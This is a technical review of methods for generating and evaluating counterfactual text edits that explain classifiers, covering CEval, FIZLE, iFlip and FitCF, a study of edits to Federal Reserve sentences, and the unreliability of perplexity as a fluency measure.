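Even an edit that the paper presents as a plain example is open to doubt. The original is a science and technology item about an email scam aimed at a police chief. The edit changes the target to Manchester United's ticketing director, and the new label is "sports". A reader could reasonably still call a story about phishing a technology story. Readers had to choose one label, so their answers don't distinguish edits that changed the topic from edits that left the text split between two topics. Offering "both" and "neither" as answers would have shown how much of the gap between readers and judges comes from texts like these.

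### Training on labels from different judges

Wrong judgments do harm when they are used as training labels. To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 original texts and their FIZLE edits, using each judge's labels for the edits in turn. They tested the trained models on ordinary texts and on the edits that readers had labelled. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four generators.

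| Who labelled the training edits | AG News, ordinary | SST2, ordinary | SNLI, ordinary | AG News, edited | SST2, edited | SNLI, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no edits in training) | 76.6 | 77.9 | 56.2 | 30.7 | 51.6 | 28.9 |
| Same model | 83.7 | 81.6 | 63.3 | 27.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 |
| Same family | 82.3 | 82.4 | 64.0 | 28.0 | 56.4 | 29.5 |
| Distilled | 84.4 | 81.6 | 63.1 | 28.1 | 55.9 | 28.0 |
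| Independent, fine-tuned | 85.4 | 84.5 | 61.4 | 26.8 | 57.2 | 30.2 |
| Independent, not fine-tuned | 83.9 | 80.9 | 63.8 | 26.6 | 55.7 | 32.1 |

Adding edits to the training data improved results on ordinary texts, whichever judge labelled them. Some of that gain must come from the larger amount of data, because the model trained without edits had only half as many training texts.

Wang and colleagues report that judges closer to the readers also produced better trained models. The averages give this little support. Models trained on the fine-tuned judges' labels did best on ordinary news and film reviews, even though those judges agreed least with the readers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this advantage arises because these judges and the model being trained have similar architectures. More accurate labels from the fine-tuned judges would also explain it. The correlation between a judge's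 closeness to the readers and the trained model's accuracy on edited texts was 0.41 for AG News and weak for the other two datasets.

On the edited news items, every model trained with edits did worse than the one trained without them. Readers kept the original topic for about 28 percent of FIZLE's news edits, so a model that always gave the original topic would have scored about 28 percent. Most of the models trained with edits scored close to that, and apparently learned very little about when an edit changes the topic.

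Which judge is used could matter more than how it is related to the generator. Phi-4 and Mistral-Large are both independent of the generator and not fine-tuned. Accuracy on the edited sentence pairs averaged 36.6 percent with Phi-4's labels, the best result of any judge, but only 27.6 percent with Mistral-Large's, which was lower than with no edits.

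## CEval: six sources of edits under one set of measures

Studies of text counterfactuals use such different texts, classifiers and measures that their scores are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues found that, among four earlier editing methods, no two had used the same datasets or the same set of measures. Their benchmark, CEval, scores six sources of edits on the same 488 IMDb reviews, and five of the six also on SNLI sentence pairs. The classifiers being explained are two BERT models, one for reviews (89 percent accurate) and one for sentence pairs (90 percent).

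Two of the sources, MiCE and GBDA, use the explained model while they edit. GBDA is an adversarial attack that adjusts many words at once to change the prediction, with penalties for unnatural text and lost meaning. CREST blanks out words and refills them as MiCE does, but checks its edits with its own classifier. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, is prompted with one worked example. The last two sources are the crowd workers and experts who edited these reviews by hand to change the correct label.

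The table shows the results for film reviews. Distance is the number of token edits, and the quality score averages ChatGPT's ratings for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency.

| Source of edits | Consults the explained model | Flip rate (explained model), % | Distance | Perplexity | Rated quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | yes | 100 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | yes | 97 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
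| CREST | no | 71 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | no | 70 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Crowd workers | no | 85 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |
| Experts | no | 81 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |

Access to the classifier raises the flip rate but makes the text less fluent. MiCE and GBDA, which have this access, flip almost every prediction but have the highest perplexity. Llama 2 has the best text scores but the lowest flip rate. The same pattern appears on sentence pairs, where GBDA flips 94 percent of predictions and Llama 2 flips 39 percent.

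### Why people's edits fail to flip the classifier

Crowd workers' edits leave the prediction unchanged for 15 percent of reviews, and experts' edits for 19 percent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, because they would expect edits that change the sentiment to flip every prediction.

Some of the fault probably lies in how the classifier reads the originals. As in the experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, an unchanged prediction means that the classifier is wrong about exactly one of the two texts. If e is its error rate on the originals, e′ its error rate on the edits and b the share of pairs where it gets both wrong, then:

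share without a flip = e + e′ − 2b

If the classifier's 89 percent accuracy holds for these 488 reviews, e is 0.11. If b is also 0, the crowd's 15 percent leaves 0.04 for e′, so the classifier may have classified as many as 96 percent of the crowd's edits correctly. MiCE isn't at this disadvantage, because it edits toward the opposite of the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

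Other failures come from incomplete edits. One reviewer complains that a film uses quantum mechanics to justify nonsensical ideas. A crowd worker called the ideas "wise" and added a closing sentence calling the movie great and recommending it to everyone, but left "postmodernistic nonsense" in place. The classifier still predicted "negative", and some readers might agree. MiCE flipped this prediction with an edit that begins "This excellent film has nothing more to say than to condemn quantum mechanics".

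### Language models as raters of text quality

Llama 2's reviews score better than the human ones on both GPT-2 perplexity and ChatGPT's ratings. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that language models rate low-perplexity text higher than people do, whether or not the models wrote it. ChatGPT may therefore rate Llama 2's reviews higher partly because they are more predictable.

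But Llama 2's text may also be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the quality is higher, which makes bias hard to isolate. The same problem arises here, because an editor that changes 74 tokens has more chances to tidy up a clumsy review than people who change 25. CEval's results don't include the perplexity of the original reviews, which would show how much tidying took place.

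The two automatic measures also disagree with each other. CREST has the second-best perplexity but the worst rating from ChatGPT. CREST's version of the quantum mechanics review calls the film "A quantum-sensical thriller", so ChatGPT's rating seems more accurate in this case.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ratings with Mistral-7B, a small open model. It gave the experts' reviews 4.81 for grammar, where ChatGPT gave 2.90, so the ratings mean little as absolute grades. The two models ranked the six sources almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 1. Their scores for individual reviews agreed much less, with correlations of about 0.4 for grammar and cohesiveness and 0.7 for fluency. For sentence pairs, ChatGPT rated Llama 2's slightly higher than the crowd's on all three qualities, but Mistral rated the crowd's higher for cohesiveness and fluency.

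To test Mistral, Nguyen and colleagues predicted that it would rate entailment pairs above contradictions, because the sentences in an entailment follow logically from each other. As predicted, Llama 2's entailment pairs averaged 4.29 for cohesiveness, compared with 2.01 for Llama 2's contradictions. They count this in Mistral's favour, but it is a drawback when the task is to edit a pair into a contradiction, because a successful edit will lose points however well written the two sentences are.

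### What the distance scores leave out

The distances in the table cover only edits that flipped the prediction. That rule can make a method look better or worse than it is. A program that failed on every difficult review would report the distance for easy ones. Llama 2 has the opposite problem. Its distance is 73.9 over successful edits but 59.2 over all of them, which means that the unsuccessful 30 percent averaged about 25 tokens:

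(59.2 − 0.70 × 73.9) / 0.30 ≈ 25

Llama 2 evidently failed when it changed too little, and the published distance leaves out those small edits. Leaving out failed edits makes little difference for the crowd workers, whose distance is 25.0 tokens over successful edits and 24.3 over all edits. GBDA's distance is 46.1 over successful edits and 64.2 over all edits. These two figures can't both be right if they were counted the same way, because GBDA's few failures would have to average about 650 tokens.

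Under this rule, each source's average also covers a different set of reviews. MiCE's average covers all 488, while Llama 2's covers about 342. A fairer comparison would use only the reviews on which every source succeeded, much as Ross and colleagues did when they compared MiCE with experts on 76 reviews.

CEval also measures diversity, the distance between two edits of the same review. Users may want several different explanations, so a higher score counts as better. But Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between diversity and distance, and the averages for the six sources on their own give about 0.86. There is a simple reason for this. Anyone can turn one edit into the other by undoing the first and applying the second, so:

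d(x′₁, x′₂) ≤ d(x, x′₁) + d(x, x′₂)

Two small edits can't differ much from each other, so diversity rewards the large edits that minimality penalises. Diversity also depends on how random the model's word choice is, which has little to do with explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered this setting for Llama 2 from 1.0 to 0.2, diversity fell from 61.6 to 28.3, while the flip rate only fell from 70 to 68 percent.

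The same inequality casts doubt on Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that MiCE could stand in for human editors. MiCE's reviews are closer to the experts' versions than any other program's, at 58.9 tokens, but the unedited originals are closer still, at 28.2. If MiCE and the experts had never changed the same places, their versions would be about 67 tokens apart, so their overlap reduces the distance by only about 8. For Llama 2 and the experts, the reduction is about 14. Llama 2 changes more words and so has more chances to overlap, but these distances are not evidence that MiCE edits like a person.

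### Edits that stop at the decision boundary

MiCE has a higher flip rate than GBDA but raises the target label's probability less, by 0.91 on average compared with 0.96. The rise is smaller because MiCE's search ends as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves a noticeable number of edited reviews with final probabilities near 0.5. For every other source, the final probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign of an overconfident classifier.

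An edit that ends at 0.51 fits the definition of a counterfactual because it shows how small a change can flip this classifier's label. But retraining the classifier could easily undo the flip, and a reader may well find the edited review mixed. Requiring a margin, as TIGTEC does, would remove these edits and make the average edit larger.

A small change in probability doesn't always mean that an edit stopped at the boundary. On sentence pairs, CREST and Llama 2 both flip 39 percent of predictions, but the target label's probability rises by 0.10 for CREST and 0.33 for Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues again attribute the smaller rise to edits that stop at the boundary. Another possible explanation is that more of CREST's flips go to a label other than the target, because the task has three labels and the flip rate counts a change to any other label, while the probability measure follows only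 the target.

### Why small edits and natural edits conflict

One short review reads, in part, "it's terrible. It is pure trash", and ends with the writer "still screwed up" 17 years after seeing the film. Edits from all six sources flipped the classifier's prediction. MiCE and CREST replaced the insults but kept "screwed up". The human editors and Llama 2 changed that phrase too, and one crowd worker's version ends with the writer still hyped about the film. Changing the phrase wasn't necessary to flip the prediction, but without that change the ending doesn't fit the praise before it.

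Most texts have this kind of redundancy. Several words point to the same label, and a classifier may switch once a few of them change. A search for the smallest edit stops there and leaves the remaining words to contradict the new ones. Making the text coherent again takes more edits. In terms of the search problem, let S be the set of texts that flip the prediction and N the set of natural texts. Then:

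min d(x, z) over z in both S and N ≥ min d(x, z) over z in S

Requiring naturalness can leave the smallest edit as it is or make it larger, but never smaller.

The few words that do change must also flip the classifier's prediction by themselves, so a program picks them for their effect on the classifier. In the review above, GBDA changed "terrible" to "complicated" and "17 years ago" to "30 years ago", neither of which a person would write to praise a film.

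A language model that rewrites freely produces fluent text because it generates each word to fit the ones before it, but it can change so many words that the label flip doesn't show which changes mattered. If an edit changes two words, there are three combinations to test: each change alone, and both together. With 74 changes, there are about 10²² combinations.

A follow-up to CEval separates the effect of forced word changes from other differences between methods. In *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) prompted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to edit the IMDb reviews. In one condition, the prompt also listed the quarter of the words that most affected the classifier's prediction, for the model to use as a guide. The flip rate barely changed, from 93 to 94 percent, as did the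 distance, from 46.2 to 45.4 tokens. Perplexity rose from 46 to 56, and the average quality rating fell from 3.15 to 2.91. They attribute the drop in quality to the forced word changes. GPT-4o-mini's perplexity rose by a similar amount, from 45 to 54.

### The same conflict on shorter texts

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane tested five methods on 1,000 film-review sentences (SST-2) and 1,000 question-and-sentence pairs (QNLI), where the label depends on whether the sentence answers the question. The classifier being explained was again BERT. HotFlip can swap in any token from the vocabulary, while CLOSS chooses among tokens that are plausible according to a language model. FIZLE, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, uses GPT-4-Turbo to write the edits. Its free version prompts the model for minimal changes, and its guided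 version limits the model's edits to words it has identified beforehand. In the table, similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance.

| Method | SST-2 flips (explained model), % | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flips (explained model), % | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63 | 0.86 | 653 | 88 | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96 | 0.75 | 489 | 99 | 0.95 | 102 |
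| Polyjuice | 35 | 0.53 | 139 | 39 | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, free | 88 | 0.70 | 277 | 42 | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85 | 0.72 | 312 | 26 | 0.85 | 80 |

CLOSS and HotFlip use the classifier's gradients, which show how sensitive its output is to each token. Their edits have the highest perplexity on both datasets, and CLOSS also has the highest flip rate on both. The prompted model's flip rate is nearly as high on sentiment, a task it handles well, but far lower on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that on tasks like QNLI, reliably identifying the words that matter to a classifier requires access to its gradients.

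CEval also reports that larger edits raise perplexity when a method swaps words but lower it when a language model rewrites the text. The two versions of FIZLE, which use the same language model, support the claim about rewriting. On both datasets, the guided version made smaller edits, flipped fewer predictions and had higher perplexity. The averages give less support to the claim about swaps. On SST-2, CLOSS changed more of each sentence than HotFlip but still had lower perplexity, presumably because it chose more plausible words.

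### Letting the classifier check a language model's edits

CEval and the comparison by McAleese and Keane both conclude by recommending that a language model write the edits and the classifier guide them. Several groups have since tried this. In the simplest version, from the follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues, the language model writes five edits of a review, the classifier labels each one, and the program keeps the smallest edit that flips the prediction. The follow-up uses the same reviews, classifier and measures as CEval.

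| Source of edits | Flip rate (explained model), % | Distance | Perplexity | Rated quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100 | 38.5 | 62 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1, one attempt | 93 | 46.2 | 46 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1, best of five | 99 | 34.6 | 48 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, best of five, ten examples in the prompt | 98 | 29.1 | 48 | not reported |
| Crowd workers | 85 | 25.0 | 52 | 2.93 |

The trade-off shrank considerably. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 makes edits 24 percent smaller than MiCE's, with 23 percent lower perplexity and almost the same flip rate. Its edits are about as small as the experts' and 16 percent larger than the crowd workers'. Part of the gain comes from the newer model, since Llama 3.1 does far better even in a single attempt than Llama 2 did in CEval.

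On sentence pairs, choosing the best of ten attempts raised Llama 3.1's flip rate from 45 to 84 percent, about level with MiCE's 85, and with smaller edits (3.7 tokens against 5.6). If each attempt had an independent 45 percent chance of success, ten attempts would almost never fail:

1 − (1 − 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 0.997

The gap between 84 and 99.7 percent means that the failures are concentrated in certain pairs, and more attempts of the same kind may not solve those pairs.

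*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) uses a BERT classifier to choose examples for the prompt. A language model first edits a varied sample of texts, guided by the words that most affect BERT's prediction. Edits that flip the prediction then serve as examples when the model edits new texts. The important words come from BERT because the language model's own picks are unreliable. When Llama 3 8B had to pick them from news items, 64.5 percent of its lists included a word that wasn't in the text.

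With Llama 3 8B on news, FitCF did better than FIZLE on all three measures. Its edits changed 0.19 tokens per original token, compared with 0.61 for FIZLE, while perplexity fell from 124 to 75 and the flip rate rose from 93.5 to 95.5 percent. These numbers use LIME, one of four techniques that Wang and colleagues tried for finding the important words. The flip rate has a weakness, because BERT checks only the examples and the language model that wrote the final edits also decides whether they flipped. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B reached only 45 percent by its own judgment in the same setting. Wang and colleagues think that it understands context better and is less easily swayed, so the gap between the two models may come from how they judge the edits.

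The check contributed little. Removing it lowered Qwen's flip rate on news from 45 to 42.5 percent, while halving the number of examples lowered the rate to 18 percent.

iFlip, the 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, returns each failed edit to the language model with feedback and stops at the first success, after at most five rounds of revision. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or a critique that the language model writes itself. On average, iFlip flipped 78.8 percent more predictions than three other methods that use language models, at a cost of 4.95 percent in semantic similarity. The average hides large differences between tasks. The table compares FIZLE's free prompt with iFlip using written critiques. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits, and BERT was the explained model.

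| Texts | Method | Flip rate (explained model), % | Semantic similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | FIZLE | 92.4 | 0.868 | 34.9 |
| Film reviews | iFlip | 99.6 | 0.895 | 36.9 |
| News | FIZLE | 41.6 | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| News | iFlip | 90.0 | 0.527 | 63.9 |
| SNLI, revised premise | FIZLE | 40.2 | 0.903 | 41.5 |
| SNLI, revised premise | iFlip | 56.6 | 0.821 | 69.5 |

On film reviews the trade-off has almost disappeared. On news, iFlip more than doubles the flip rate but loses a quarter of the similarity, and on sentence pairs it loses both similarity and fluency for a modest gain. Three people who rated edits of ten news items still preferred iFlip's. They gave its edits 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction and FIZLE's 2.93. The other methods often changed only some mentions of a person or company, which left the item half edited, so their smaller edits were apparently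 too small for these readers.

The content of the feedback has a fairly small effect on the flip rate. With FIZLE's prompt, OLMo2-7B, the smallest model in the study, flipped 30.8 percent of news predictions. The rate rose to 74.2 percent with revision but no feedback, 79.4 percent with feedback that named random words, and 73.5 percent with written critiques. When Wang and colleagues made the critique version keep revising after a success, its flip rate fell to 54.8 percent because later revisions undid earlier flips. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the classifier to check whether an edit flipped the prediction, and stopping when it did.

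Such edits fit the classifier that checked them. When Wang and colleagues tested the Llama edits on RoBERTa instead of BERT, iFlip's flip rate on film reviews fell from 99.6 to 94.2 percent, while FIZLE's rose from 92.4 to 95.6. iFlip's lead on reviews therefore came from BERT's decision boundary and not from a clearer change of sentiment. This is not a defect if the edits are meant to explain BERT.

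All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, especially on news and sentence pairs. But a model that writes better edits does not necessarily explain a classifier better. In their 2025 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on IMDb with the labels reversed, so that it called most good reviews negative and was right only 17 percent of the time. They told the language models about the reversal. With a list of the classifier's important words but no check on the results, Llama 3.1 flipped 28 percent of this classifier's predictions, compared with 94 percent of BERT's. With the check but no list, it flipped 76 percent, and with both it flipped 46 percent. Llama had mostly edited by its own criteria for a positive review, which flips a classifier's prediction only if the classifier uses similar criteria. A high flip rate on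 an accurate classifier is therefore weak evidence that the edits show what that classifier relies on.

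## Central bank statements: automatic scores against readers' ratings

Perplexity and edit distance are quick substitutes for asking people how an edited text reads. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares these automatic scores with people's ratings. The texts are sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. A sentence is hawkish if it points towards tighter policy, such as higher interest rates to hold down inflation, dovish if it points towards looser policy, and neutral if it does neither. About half of the 494 test sentences are neutral, and the median sentence length in the dataset is 28 words.

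These labels are harder to assign than the sentiment of a film review. The model being explained is a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on the same kind of sentences. It is right only 71 percent of the time, according to Dobiczek's master's thesis (2024), which has the same title as the paper.

### Three generators and two groups of raters

For each sentence, Dobiczek and colleagues drew a target label at random and used three programs to edit the sentence towards it. Polyjuice rewrites parts of the sentence without using the classifier being explained. PPLM keeps the start of the sentence, sometimes all of it, and GPT-2 continues the text while a second classifier steers the word choice towards the target label. RELITC works much like MiCE, but fills the blanks one at a time, using a language model trained on Federal Reserve sentences. Each program made five attempts per sentence. Of the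 attempts that the explained classifier assigned to the target label, the researchers kept the one with the highest score for that label. If there were none, they kept a random attempt.

Native English speakers then rated the fluency of three edits of each of 100 sentences. Five people rated each edit, which makes 1,500 ratings. Central bank employees rated the edits of only five of these sentences, for both fluency and plausibility. According to the thesis, there were nine of these employees, from three central banks.

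Earlier studies often asked raters little more than whether a text "reads like good English", so Dobiczek and colleagues wrote longer definitions. They told raters that a fluent text is grammatical, correctly spelled and capitalised, uses terms and names in the usual way and is "intuitively acceptable", and that unfinished sentences count against it. A score of 5 meant that the text met the definition completely, 3 that it had several mistakes but was still interpretable, and 1 that it was not fluent or grammatical English.

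The experts' instructions defined a plausible edit as one that resembles real texts from the domain, has the sentiment of the target label and contains only changes that make sense in context. A score of 3 meant several mistakes but the right sentiment, and 1 meant nonsensical changes. This definition is broader than the usual one because it also requires the edited text's correct label to be the target label. A low score can therefore mean either that no central bank would write the sentence or that the sentence is ordinary but still neutral.

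### The best perplexity and the worst fluency

The automatic scores in the table cover all test sentences. Edit distance is apparently in characters, divided by the length of the text.

| Generator | Target label reached (explained model), % | Edit distance | Perplexity | Fluency, native speakers (1–5) | Fluency, experts (1–5) | Plausibility, experts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 51 | 0.69 | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
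| Polyjuice | 34 | 0.31 | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 74 | 0.14 | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

PPLM has by far the best perplexity, but both groups of readers found its texts the least fluent. RELITC has the worst perplexity and the highest fluency ratings. Its lead over Polyjuice among native speakers is only 0.03 points, well within sampling error, so the reversal between perplexity and rated fluency depends mainly on PPLM.

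PPLM writes up to a fixed number of tokens and then stops, often in the middle of a sentence. Raters were told to count that as a fault, but perplexity averages over the tokens that are present, so it doesn't penalize a missing ending. This explains the mismatch between PPLM's perplexity and its ratings better than bias in the scoring model does. PPLM writes with GPT-2, and a larger version of GPT-2 computed the perplexities, but PPLM still had the lowest perplexity when Dobiczek and colleagues repeated the calculation with a small model from another developer and with a GPT-2 variant trained on financial text. It scored 36 and 44, while the other two generators stayed above 100.

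Across individual texts, the correlations were:

| Readers' rating | Perplexity | Perplexity ratio | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, native speakers | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Fluency, experts | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.56 |
| Plausibility, experts | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

If low perplexity meant fluent text, the fluency correlations in the first column would be strongly negative. Only the two correlations between edit distance and fluency are statistically significant. The native speakers' results come from 300 edited texts, enough to show that any overall relationship with perplexity is weak. The experts' results come from about 15 texts, so a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.42 to 0.60, and a measured −0.56 with anything from about −0.83 to −0.07.

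Pooling the three generators also affects these correlations. PPLM combines low perplexity with low fluency, which by itself would raise the correlation between the two to about +0.07, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. The native speakers' correlation of −0.06 is therefore compatible with a weak relationship in the expected direction among texts from the same generator. Pooling has the opposite effect on the correlation for edit distance. PPLM's edits are large and read badly, so the differences between the three generators would produce a correlation of about −0.17, most of the observed −0.21, even if edit size made no difference within any of them. The thesis likewise reports no significant correlation within any single generator.

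### Fluent sentences that experts did not believe

Experts rated RELITC's edits as the most fluent but less plausible than Polyjuice's. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the lower plausibility to misused domain terms. RELITC has learned the vocabulary of monetary policy but uses it in the wrong places, whereas Polyjuice mostly leaves specialist words unchanged.

An example from the thesis shows the difference. The task was to turn a dovish sentence, which says that market-based measures of inflation compensation "remained low", into a hawkish one. Inflation compensation is the extra return that investors demand because they expect prices to rise. Polyjuice changed "low" to "high", which is what an economist would do. RELITC changed "compensation" to "unemployment", giving "inflation unemployment remained low". A reader without training in economics might not notice that there is no such thing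 as "inflation unemployment".

The experts' comments on another sentence were less favourable to Polyjuice. In the original, the expansion in economic activity "is still robust", and the target label was dovish. RELITC's version was "the impact of the response is still robust", which is grammatical, but all three experts quoted on it found it unclear. Polyjuice produced the broken phrase "the information was not suggests", yet one expert thought the result sounded a bit more dovish. PPLM's version changed the subject to securities "not covered by the exchange act". One expert saw a dovish signal in this and another did not.

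Polyjuice and RELITC differ in plausibility by 0.33 points, on about five texts each, so the comments are better evidence than the averages. It matters more that all three generators averaged below 3, the score for a flawed text with the right sentiment. The classifier accepted edits more readily than the experts did. It gave the target label to 74 percent of RELITC's edits and 34 percent of Polyjuice's, the reverse of the experts' order. Because the classifier is wrong on three sentences in ten, a flip is weak evidence that an economist would accept the new label.

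The automatic measure of plausibility matched the experts' ratings no better than perplexity did. It is the average distance between the classifier's vector for an edited sentence and its vectors for real sentences with the target label, so a lower score should mean a more plausible edit. But PPLM had the lowest score and the lowest expert rating, while Polyjuice had the highest of both. The scores differ by less than 5 percent, though, so they hardly separate the generators.

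Newer language models would probably misuse fewer terms. Dobiczek and colleagues gave GPT-4o some example sentences for each label and asked for at most five changes. It reached the target label 88 percent of the time on 25 sentences. One edit sensibly made a dovish sentence neutral by changing inflation that was "running at a fairly low rate" and might edge down to inflation at "a stable rate" that might fluctuate. Nobody rated these edits, so it's unclear whether experts would have believed them.

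### Why perplexity misjudges good text

Perplexity is still in common use. *Macro* (2026), which presents a method for writing counterfactuals in several languages, uses it as the only automatic measure of fluency. But perplexity fails even on text that has not been edited into a counterfactual. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to compute it for 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had selected for their quality. The scores averaged 412 with a standard deviation of 3,546, but they should have been similar if perplexity measured quality.

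Length explains much of the spread in perplexity. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. The first words of any text are hard to predict because little comes before them, and a short text has few later words to bring the average down. One sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77, the next scored 188, and the two joined scored 61. Averaging their losses by length would give about 107, so the further drop to 61 comes from context, because the second sentence is easier to predict once the first has mentioned Nero. The Federal Reserve sentences, with a median of 28 words, are mostly in the range where perplexity is unstable.

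Repetition lowers perplexity, although it usually makes a text worse. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, the average fell from 412 to 36, and only 2.4 percent of the passages scored worse than before. With twelve repeats it fell to 4.8. A language model that has just read a phrase finds a copy of it easy to predict. If a text has n tokens and perplexity P, and someone adds m copied tokens that the model predicts with certainty, the new perplexity is:

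P′ = P^(n/(n+m))

Repeating a whole text once under this assumption takes a perplexity of 100 down to 10.

Punctuation affects perplexity out of proportion to its importance. Removing only the last punctuation mark of each passage raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280 in a version of the test that included the shortest passages. A closing full stop is usually easy to predict, so deleting it removes one of the lowest losses from the average over tokens. By the same arithmetic as above, removing one such token raises a perplexity of 50 by about 4 percent in a 100-token text, but by about 54 percent in a ten-token text.

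RELITC's formatting may partly explain its poor perplexity. In the sentence about economic activity, it put a space before a colon and wrote everything in lower case, including "federal reserve bank of new york". Readers noticed the missing capitals but could still read the sentence.

Rare words that fit well cause the opposite error to repetition. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied ways to make a language model write about a given concept, such as carrots or socks. The methods included prompts, extra training and direct changes to the model's internal activity. One model, asked to describe a sound, compared rustling fabric to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Writing of this kind tends to have a higher perplexity because it is original. These scores, from a newer language model than GPT-2, show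 both problems:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated six times | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency, as rated by a judge model, was 0. Macocco and colleagues also rated about 1,200 texts themselves, and their ratings matched the judge's exactly on 85 percent of them. The lack of correlation is therefore unlikely to be due to poor ratings from the judge.

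A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and it worked because the typical failure in these experiments was repetition. The carrot text has 3 different words out of 18, a ratio of 0.17, while the question about its sound has 6 out of 7, or 0.86. Edited sentences usually fail in other ways. Polyjuice's broken clause about economic activity has 13 different words out of 14, a ratio of 0.93, so the measure would rank it above the well-formed question. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the measure would be sensitive enough for subtler faults.

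Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion about written explanations of a model's predictions. Tautological text can score as well as real explanations, or better, on measures based only on word probabilities or word counts. They propose combining fluency with lexical diversity, which would flag the carrots example but not "inflation unemployment".

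### What the perplexity ratio repairs

A perplexity ratio close to 1 is a better target than the lowest possible perplexity. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), language models rewrote machine-written text in a human style. Passages by people had a GPT-2 perplexity of 24. Rewrites by two smaller models came close, at about 27, but Mistral-7B's scored 9, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were too smooth to pass for human writing.

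The ratio also adjusts for features the two texts share. Central bank sentences contain many terms to which a general language model assigns low probability, and these raise the perplexity of the original as well as the edit. If the two texts are about the same length, the effect of length largely cancels too.

Anything that the edit itself introduces remains. Take a 30-token sentence with a perplexity of 60, and suppose that a program keeps it whole and adds 25 bland tokens that would have a perplexity of 15 by themselves:

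exp[(30 · log 60 + 25 · log 15) / 55] ≈ 32

The ratio is about 0.53, and it would be the same if the added text broke off halfway through a clause. An apt but unusual word raises the ratio, and a repeated phrase lowers it. A ratio near 1 can also result from two faults that cancel out, such as a nonsensical term early in the sentence and predictable padding at the end.

In the Federal Reserve study, the average ratio was 0.78 for PPLM, 1.67 for RELITC and 1.80 for Polyjuice. PPLM is still the closest to 1, so the ratio ranks the least fluent generator first, just as raw perplexity does. Polyjuice's average is also unreliable because a few extreme edits contribute much of it, as its standard deviation of 4.6 shows. Reporting the median would reduce the effect of those edits, but it would not correct how the ratio ranks good and bad sentences.

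### Why small edits may read better

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that readers prefer methods that make minimal changes. This seems to contradict CEval, where a language model that rewrote freely got better scores for text quality than programs that searched for small edits. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the difference to the specialist domain, since a wider range of simple changes may pass as natural in a film review than in a central bank statement.

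The generators are at least as likely an explanation. When RELITC changes 14 percent of a sentence, Federal Reserve staff wrote the other 86 percent, so raters are mostly grading the staff's prose. Each replacement can also introduce an error. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, a sentence with 4 replacements would be free of errors 81 percent of the time, and one with 20 only 36 percent of the time. Free rewriting improves a text only if the program writes about as well as the original author. Llama 2 could match the writers of casual film reviews, but GPT-2, which PPLM uses, could not match Federal Reserve staff on monetary policy.

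This limits the claim that small edits and natural edits conflict. A 28-word sentence has fewer leftover words to contradict the new ones than a long review does. When a weak program writes the edits, the risk of adding errors can outweigh the benefit of removing contradictions, in which case the smaller edit is also more natural. A larger edit may be more natural if the program is strong. The argument that requiring naturalness can never shrink the smallest successful edit still holds, because it is about possible texts rather than the programs that write them.

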